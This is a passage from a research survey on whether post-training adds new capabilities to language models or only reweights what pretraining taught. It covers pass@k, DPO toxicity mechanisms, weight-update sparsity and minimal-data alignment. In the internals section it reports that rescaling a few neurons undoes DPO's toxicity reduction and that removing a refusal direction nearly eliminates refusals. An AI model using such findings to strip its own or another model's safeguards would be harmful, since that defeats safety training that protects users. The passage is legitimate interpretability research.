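A model can also reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with the DAPO recipe beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

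Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only final answers makes correct reasoning more likely, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time, and half of a model's attempts use correct reasoning. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.55. Attempts with correct reasoning receive 0.35 more than this on average, and attempts with faulty reasoning 0.35 less, so on average training favours correct reasoning.

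Guessing doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting models also caught up with the trained ones on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues' result is good evidence against the claim that training narrows correct reasoning, at least for the model they tested. But it doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because ideal reweighting would also raise the rate of correct reasoning at every k.

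### Models with known pretraining data

Outsiders rarely know what data an open model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether a method that appears after reinforcement learning is new to the model. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats: simple programs, programs in a different style, and ordinary language.

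In one study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on school mathematics problems. Within one pass through the problems, nearly all of a model's answers were in a single format, and accuracy rose most as the model switched to that format. For one 150-million-parameter model, pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell slightly by the end of training. A larger KL penalty preserved some answers in another format and kept pass@64 stable, with little loss of accuracy.

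During reinforcement learning, the models usually settled on the format in which they had been most accurate after pretraining, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the second program style and 28% in the simpler one, but switched to the simpler one. When the researchers doubled the pretraining data in the second style, the model settled on that style even though its answers in the simpler one had been more accurate, and overall accuracy fell. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to answer in ordinary language.

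Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed how often the model used each format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. It also made a model pretrained on a single set of solutions more accurate, so it improved performance within a format too.

A newer experiment of this kind gives the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add capabilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on sequences of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". The pretraining text showed rules applied one at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward only if its output was well formed and ended with that letter.

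On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. With the two rules above, for instance, it could turn "bae" straight into "a". The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at using the original rules, and valid shortcuts became common only later. It also reused shortcuts it had found earlier in training.

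Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own successful attempts improved performance faster at first but then levelled off, and it led to many invalid shortcuts. The checker compared only the final letter with the target, so a successful attempt could contain an invalid step, which SFT would train the model to copy. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, and it made steps common among the failures less likely.

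Pretraining still determined what reinforcement learning could build. Models that had seen few chains of consecutive simplifying steps never reliably developed shortcuts, and showing them more nonconsecutive simplifying steps did not help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also finds that earlier training matters. On its synthetic reasoning tasks, an intermediate training stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems, with the same total compute.

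The token limit makes the string experiment less decisive. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems using the rules it knew, so training may have partly taught it to use fewer tokens. But Abdulsalam and colleagues also taught Qwen3-4B single steps for simplifying logic circuits by SFT, then applied reinforcement learning, which again produced valid shortcuts. The model correctly applied one kind of shortcut on seven of nine test circuits, although no example had shown it and no training problem had required it, so memorising rewarded answers could not explain the result.

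*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers another kind of evidence for discovery. Several models made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly began solving the training tasks. However, reweighting existing behaviors can produce the same curve. If training multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor at each step, going from one in a million to 1% takes as long as going from 1% to 99%, so the model would seem to make almost no progress for the first half of that time.

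### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to settle the dispute by defining a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. The budget has to be finite because every sequence has a nonzero probability, so a model with unlimited sampling could produce any behaviour. Post-training *elicits* a capability if it makes a behaviour within the accessible support more reliable, and *creates* one if it changes the accessible support.

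ProRL counts as having created the ability to solve the dice problems if the budget is four attempts, but as having only elicited it if the budget is 8,192. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the budget, the sampling method and the test.

Some researchers distinguish rare answers, which more sampling would uncover, from answers behind a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps. This distinction depends on how many answers are sampled. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will succeed about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The model could already produce each step before training, but a few thousand samples would almost certainly not have included the whole solution.

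Accessible support largely renames the dispute, but it also turns a vague question into one that researchers can answer, provided they state the budget. Yue and colleagues could then be right that training adds little at 1,024 attempts on common mathematics tests, while Abdulsalam and colleagues are right that it adds a great deal at the same budget on their tasks. Li and Liu's framework also distinguishes what training does from which method is used. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can widen the range of solutions a model can reach, while reinforcement learning may only make familiar answers more frequent. Tests on untrained kinds of problem, like the one with logic circuits, show whether the model learned a method or a set of answers, which a count of attempts can't show.

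### The argument from small compute

Since 2022, when OpenAI based its argument on post-training's small share of compute, some developers have disclosed much larger shares. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek put its post-training compute budget at more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. Many developers publish no such figure, so these two disclosures don't establish an industry average.

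A larger share of compute for reinforcement learning removes the premise of OpenAI's argument, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning adds capabilities. Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on generating answers. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining has a target for every token. Ten per cent of the compute may therefore contribute far less than ten per cent of what the model learns. But a small amount of well-chosen information can have a large effect, for example by making each step of a long solution more reliable.

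### What the small models cannot settle

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most training runs date from 2025. The results don't establish a limit on what current frontier systems can do, and those systems have solved major open problems in mathematics. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

Public reports of the new proofs don't separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Many of the proofs came from internal models whose base versions outsiders can't sample for comparison. A proof that no one had written before shows that the whole system can go beyond its training text, but not which stage of training made that possible. Such a proof may consist largely of familiar steps in a combination that the base model would almost never have produced.

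## What changes in the weights and internal representations

In the best-studied comparison of models' internals before and after post-training, DPO made models much less toxic but left in place the parts that produce toxic text. Post-training as a whole seems to preserve a model's internal distinction between true and false statements but change how the model represents refusal. Reinforcement learning changes far fewer of the stored weights than SFT does, although rounding is much of the reason so few change.

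### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. As it reads, the network keeps a vector x of 1,024 numbers for each token, and each of its 24 layers adds something to that vector. Much of what a layer adds comes from 4,096 units called neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it fires, and a value vector v, which it adds to x when it does. Together, a layer's neurons add

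Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where g is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A value vector makes a token more likely if it points in a similar direction to that token's own vector.

To find toxic directions, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal vectors. It learned a single direction that separated toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, and found that the tokens these promoted most were largely swear words and insults. Because a probe shows only that information is present, they also subtracted one of these value vectors from the last layer's output, which lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

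The next step was to train GPT-2 with DPO. In each training pair, the preferred text was the model's own continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation steered towards toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, an increase of 0.07 nats in loss per token.

The weights barely changed. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A similarity of 0.99 would still allow a vector to change by 14% of its length, but these changes were much smaller. The toxic value vectors were almost unchanged but activated less.

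Lee and colleagues traced this to many tiny shifts in earlier layers, which together move x away from the keys of the toxic neurons. Most of these shifts are in the value vectors of neurons that are inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative output instead of zero, so moving x in one direction requires shifting the neuron's value vector in the opposite direction.

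Suppose x · k is 0.5 for a toxic neuron, and a thousand inactive neurons in earlier layers each output −0.05. If DPO shifts each of their value vectors enough to raise its dot product with k by 0.02, each neuron lowers x · k by 0.001. Together they lower it from 0.5 to −0.5, and the toxic neuron's output drops from 0.35 to −0.15, even though no single vector has moved far.

Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons (about 0.002% of the model's weights) by ten brought toxicity back to 0.458 without raising perplexity. This is good evidence that the model could still write toxic text. It is weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed it, because the larger keys make the neurons fire about ten times as strongly wherever they still fire a little, but don't move x back to where it was. The same probe was used to find the toxic neurons and to steer the rejected texts, so the training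 data targeted the probe's direction. Ordinary human preferences may not line up so closely with one direction.

### A wider account from four models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons, in which case quietening them directly should have the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means copying internal values from one model into another and seeing how the output changes, on GPT-2 medium and the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model to their average outputs after DPO, then repeated the test with every neuron that DPO had moved away from toxicity.

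| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall from patching 256 toxic neurons | Share from patching all neurons that moved away from toxicity | Added loss on Wikipedia text after DPO, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% | 0.25 |

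The toxic neurons explain at most a quarter of the fall in toxicity. DPO slightly changed the outputs of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the rest contributed more, so the fall in toxicity was the difference between two large, opposing totals. (GPT-2's scores differ from the earlier ones because this study used a different toxicity classifier.)

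Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average output was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the output of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised the output of those that point away. In Llama, each group held about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2, 90% had negative outputs before DPO, and only 7% were neurons with positive outputs that point towards toxicity, the kind the earlier account emphasised.

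The four groups describe the change but aren't evidence of four mechanisms, since two yes-or-no properties will divide any set of neurons into four. The patching test is also biased toward a good result because it leaves out all the neurons that moved the wrong way, which is probably why patching could beat DPO.

In a further experiment, the researchers used nothing from the DPO model. They changed the output of the 55% of neurons most aligned with or against the probe by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Toxicity in Llama fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and in the other three models it fell slightly further than after DPO. So tiny changes across a network can be enough to match DPO's reduction in toxicity, although this doesn't prove that DPO works this way.

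The last column of the table shows how much next-token prediction loss rose after preference training. These models went straight from pretraining to DPO, so SFT can't be responsible for the increase. Llama became considerably worse at predicting text, with loss rising by 0.75 nats per token, even though its value vectors barely changed (their cosine similarity with the originals was 0.99).

Most of that damage seems to have been unnecessary to reduce toxicity. Patching the neurons that moved away from toxicity reproduced most or all of the fall in toxicity and left the loss on Wikipedia text almost unchanged, though the patched models' continuations overlapped slightly less with the real ones. The training pairs came from the GPT-2 study, so the larger models may have been damaged more partly because they were trained on text they were unlikely to generate.

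### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines post-training as a whole, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compares each base model with a version that had only SFT and with the developer's own Instruct model, which had been through every stage. The SFT-only models came from other developers, so the difference between them and the Instruct models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

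To find where a model represents facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it on the false one, replacing the vector at one layer and one token with the saved version. If this shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", that position carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the model carried that information.

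The maps of where information about a fact passes through the network were almost the same for the base and post-trained Llama models, with correlations of about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. The method sets weak effects to zero before comparing maps, so the correlations mainly show that the strongest positions did not change. The maps also don't measure how many facts the network knows.

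Vectors copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but vectors copied in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

**Truthfulness.** Researchers computed a direction for truth by averaging a model's internal vectors over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. They derived the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The direction from Llama's base model classified statements as true or false from the Instruct model's internal vectors with 81–99% accuracy, compared with 82–99% for the Instruct model's own direction.

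Adding or subtracting the base model's direction could also push the Instruct model's answers from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or back. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, the base model's direction scored 0.66–0.90 and the Instruct model's own scored 0.62–0.88.

This is strong evidence that the two models separate simple true and false statements in the same way, but a model could keep the direction that separates them and still get worse at recalling facts or at something unrelated. For example, RLHF made GPT-3 worse at translation, and there is no reason to expect a probe for truth to detect that.

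**Refusal.** The same kind of subtraction, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, gives a direction for refusal. The researchers removed this direction from a model's internal vectors to prevent refusals, or added it to cause them. They measured refusals by counting answers that opened with phrases such as "I can't". The table shows the results for Llama's Instruct model.

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests when removed | Refusals of harmless requests when added |
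|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT-only model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, so post-training seems to have changed how the model represents refusal. But the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent harmfulness and be only loosely connected to refusal. Transfer also wasn't always poor, since adding the base model's direction to the SFT-only model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

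Post-trained models tend to be overconfident, and *entropy neurons* were a plausible cause. These last-layer neurons have large weights and make the whole distribution over tokens sharper or flatter, but hardly affect which token ranks first. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model by their weights. The base and post-trained models largely shared the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

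That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the test compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly they fire. The toxicity studies show that neurons with almost unchanged weights can behave quite differently after training. No one has yet explained at this level why post-trained models are overconfident.

### Counting the weights that change

Another approach counts how many weights differ after training, without interpreting the changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning, a category in which they include DPO and KTO, changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights. SFT changed 85% to 94% in the models they compared.

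They treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. The results depend on that tolerance, as these figures for published models show:

| Model | Method and training signal | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Weights changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO, preferences | 19% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO, preferences | 5% | 12% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, answers marked good or bad | 4% | 28% |
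| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO, rewards for mathematics | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO, rewards for mathematics | 31% | 32% |

The PPO model in the table was trained on mathematics, so its figure doesn't measure the effect of human preferences. The DPO figures are the table's clearest evidence about preference training.

The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and their average rank was over 99% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Even a change to a small share of the weights can have full rank. If training changed only the diagonal entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, for example, it would change 0.1% of the weights, but the change would have full rank. A tiny change in one direction also adds as much to the rank as a large one, so a high rank doesn't mean that all the directions matter.

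Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with a reinforcement-learning method for mathematics, while freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better, and 94% of the weights in the new DPO model matched those from the original run to within the tolerance. Evidently the frozen weights didn't need to be updated, at least once a full run had identified them.

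Preference-based training doesn't always produce sparse changes. DPO changed 92% of the weights in Zephyr 7B, where the researchers consider the preference pairs to be far from what the model would write. SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only 9%. The researchers conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on familiar text. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference, which counts against the suggestion in both toxicity studies that this kind of penalty keeps the changes small. But many of the comparisons use published models trained with different settings, so they can't separate the effect of familiar text from that of smaller training steps.

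### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Around 0.01, two neighbouring values are 0.0100098 and 0.0100708. If a weight is at the lower value and a training step adds 0.000003, the result, 0.0100128, rounds back to 0.0100098. A step must cover half the gap, or about 0.00003, to change the stored weight. In general, the threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size.

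Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps aren't lost. In the example, the bfloat16 value would jump after eleven steps in the same direction, but it might never move if the steps kept changing direction.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of their bfloat16 values stayed the same.

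They attribute this mainly to small learning rates. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step is typically about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. At their rate of 0.000003, one step should usually register only in weights smaller than about 0.0008, and roughly 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. Developers can't raise the rate much, because reinforcement learning became unstable above about 0.000005 in these experiments.

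Miahi and Belilovsky didn't test preference training, but the same arithmetic should apply to it. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 for their DPO run. At that rate, the weight in the example would need 62 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same training step in two number formats. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five reinforcement-learning set-ups, none of which was preference training. In each, an update changed over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 ones. In one run, an 8-bit format reduced the share to 0.07%. Each step therefore adjusted nearly every weight, and the sparsity appeared when the software rounded the results.

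### What remains after allowing for rounding

A fixed tolerance can overstate how many weights stay unchanged, because it ignores the size of each weight. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a tolerance of 0.00001 counts it as unchanged, although bfloat16 easily distinguishes the two values. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bfloat16 value was identical. By this measure, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left 36% to 92% unchanged.

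The choice of measure can greatly change the share of weights counted as unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance and found 77% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues found 54% in the same model. The results for SFT and reinforcement learning also overlap more than the first reports suggested. In *Sparsity Curse*, 60% of weights were unchanged in one SFT model and only 47% in one reinforcement-learning model.

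In the fairest comparison, SFT and GRPO started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and reached similar accuracy on mathematics, but SFT left 19% of the stored weights unchanged and GRPO left 68%. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning in another experiment, the updates lost most of their sparsity. Differences in learning rate could therefore explain much of the gap, and I know of no comparison that holds both learning rate and accuracy fixed.

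Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only amplifies a real pattern in where the changes fall. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. When the researchers scrambled a layer's internal coordinates without altering its output, the overlap with an unscrambled run fell to chance. But rounding alone could produce some of this, because small changes survive rounding most easily in small weights, and scrambling a layer alters which of its weights are small.

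Zhu and colleagues' evidence on preference training comes from DPO and SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. In both, the dominant directions of the weight matrices rotated only slightly, as they did after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In the models they examined, SFT rotated these directions much more. Measuring rotation is more informative than counting changed weights because it reflects how large the changes are and how they combine.

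Even an accurate count of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. By Mukherjee and colleagues' measure, 86% of the weights in DeepSeek's V3 base model stayed the same when reinforcement learning turned it into R1-Zero, a reasoning model. In GPT-2, rescaling 0.002% of the weights was enough to undo DPO's effect on toxicity.

Sparse changes can also be hard to combine. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of models that had started from the same weights, using several standard methods such as averaging. On school mathematics, merged SFT models scored above the average of the two original models, but merged reinforcement-learning models scored below it. The changes from separate reinforcement-learning runs were nearly at right angles to each other. Two runs can therefore alter many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. Each model's gains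 can also depend on a particular combination of small changes, which merging disrupts.

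## How much training adds the behaviour, and how easily it is undone

Training on a thousand examples, or a prompt of about a thousand tokens, can make a base model answer much like a chat assistant. High scores in mathematics usually take more training, though a strong base model can need little. Further training can quickly reverse a newly taught behaviour, but the longer the model first trained on that behaviour, the faster it relearns it, so some effect of the first training remains. These results don't show that a post-trained model still predicts text as well as its base model did.

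### A thousand examples, or none

Zhou and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and wrote or edited the other 250. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

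Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. DaVinci003 started from a different base model, so LIMA's result against it doesn't show that RLHF adds little to SFT.

Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining. In a separate test on a 7B model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers.

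Instead of training, Lin and colleagues used a prompt called URIAL, which puts general instructions and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's question. The example answers are friendly and well organised, and in one, the assistant refuses a harmful request and offers other help. OpenAI models scored the answers to 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity, accuracy and safety.

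| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with ordinary, unpolished examples in the prompt, so the style of the examples and the added instructions mattered a lot. The result is good evidence that base models can already act as assistants, but weaker evidence about harder skills such as coding, mathematics and agent tasks, which Lin and colleagues say may still require training.

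### Where more training keeps helping

A model can get higher chat ratings than another model that solves far more problems correctly. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each. The copy trained on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and the copy trained on similar mathematics problems solved 46.5%. Yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA copy's answers to these problems in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

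They also fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples D, and tested them on mathematics, programming, precise instructions and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 1.58. When another model sorted Llama 3's mistakes by type, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The hypothesis therefore describes the format of answers better than their accuracy.

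SFT can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3 8B's pretraining data and wrote questions that required an extra step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score on these questions from 12% to 37%. A version that had already learned to reason in steps made a similar gain, from 27% to 55%. The earlier training made more difference when the prompt supplied the event, with the base model scoring 34% and the version trained to reason scoring 71%.

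All these experiments used SFT. In a summary of this work and a second study, Raghavendra writes that preference training provides a weaker signal per example, and that this signal is more useful when SFT has already taught the format.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from reasoning inside the network. They took Llama 2 base models and trained only the output matrix, which turns the final internal vector into token scores, to match the chat models' next-token probabilities as closely as possible. This training can change which tokens a model favours for a given internal vector, but not how the earlier layers process the text.

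The altered models produced no more toxic or harmful answers than the chat models. On average, they achieved 78% of the chat models' gain on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but only 58% of the gain on GSM8K. The 7B base model solved 3.7% of the GSM8K problems, the altered version 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%.

One of the problems is to find the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. The altered model set out the steps and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The chat model gave the correct total. The new layout led the altered model to a better method, so style and reasoning are hard to separate even here.

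### Measuring adaptation in bits

Researchers on both sides had counted different things, such as examples, prompt tokens or changed weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of them into the length of a computer program. The program has to do a task T, which consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. It can use a model's weights θ free of charge, but anything else specific to the task has to be inside the program. The complexity of reaching a score δ is

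C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P in bits : average score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

A program that solves school mathematics problems written in English would presumably have to be very long if it couldn't use a language model. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many such tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report how the best score changes with program length, without setting a threshold for "short" or for a good score.

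No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so they built programs in three ways and kept the best at each length:

- A prompting program stores instructions or worked examples and puts them before each question.
- A training program stores examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
- An adapter program stores a set of additional weights, learned in advance, and attaches them to the model.

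The first two kinds use the language model to compress the text they store. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. In the earlier example, "all", with a probability of 0.44, would take 1.2 bits, and "that", with a probability of 0.08, would take 3.6. The compressed length of a text is the model's next-token loss on it, summed over its tokens and measured in bits. A program of a given length can therefore store more worked solutions if the base model predicts them well.

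### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of OLMo 3. Without adaptation, these base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. Adapting OLMo 3 32B with a 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised its score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised OLMo 3 7B's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

Much of such a short program is ordinary code, since the prompting script alone takes about 3,700 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, as the shortest programs generally did, its examples took up only about 650 bits. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so that is less than half a bit per problem, far too little to store the answers. Most of the ability must already have been in the base model, which strongly supports the hypothesis at that level of accuracy.

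Further gains required much longer programs. The 32B model reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet image. This was six points higher, with a program 275 times as long, and even longer programs hardly improved on it. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence, because the length of the program depends on the target score. LIMA and URIAL show that a small amount of information can achieve a lot, and Raghavendra and colleagues show that more information continues to help.

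The new measure also changes the interpretation of the output-layer experiment, because a change confined to the last layer can contain more information than one that affects the whole network. In Llama 2 7B, the output matrix has about 131 million entries, so storing a 16-bit change to each would take 2.1 billion bits. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of OLMo 3 7B, they got neither a short program nor high accuracy.

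### How post-training shortens the program

Pretraining made good scores possible. The best program for OLMo 3 7B with random weights solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, and the best with pretrained weights solved 67.6%. But reaching the pretrained model's best score took a program of about 5 million bits. The score of SmolLM3's base model levelled off only when the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the space needed to store its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model.

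After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either model. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what pretraining taught, in the sense that a far shorter program can now reach the same performance.

However, the program would also become shorter if post-training had taught the skill from scratch. If a base model had never seen Basque and post-training included a complete Basque course, a short prompt would then be enough to get a translation into Basque. Only short programs that work on the base model, such as the one with 4,358 bits, are evidence that a skill came from pretraining.

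The comparison of base and post-trained models has other limits. All the lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. Both models were post-trained on training data for GSM8K and for the test of precise instructions, which could explain part of the improvement. The base checkpoints also seem to come from the end of the first stage of pretraining. If so, the difference includes the effect of the later stages, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. The measure does not isolate preference training either, since OLMo 3's post-trained version was trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

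Program length also doesn't measure computing time. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned to play Go at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. The rules and training procedure fit in a short program, but the random network didn't already know Go. Similarly, a short program could put a language model through a long course of reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. A short program is good evidence that the model already had an ability only if the program also does little computation, as a prompt does.

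### Why further training might undo the behaviour

If a little training can add a behaviour, a little more might remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, later revised) that this follows from the sizes of the datasets. They also treat a language model as a compressor, one that must compress all its training data with a single code. The pretraining data D₁ is very large, the post-training data D₂ is much smaller, and someone then adds a small amount of new data D₃.

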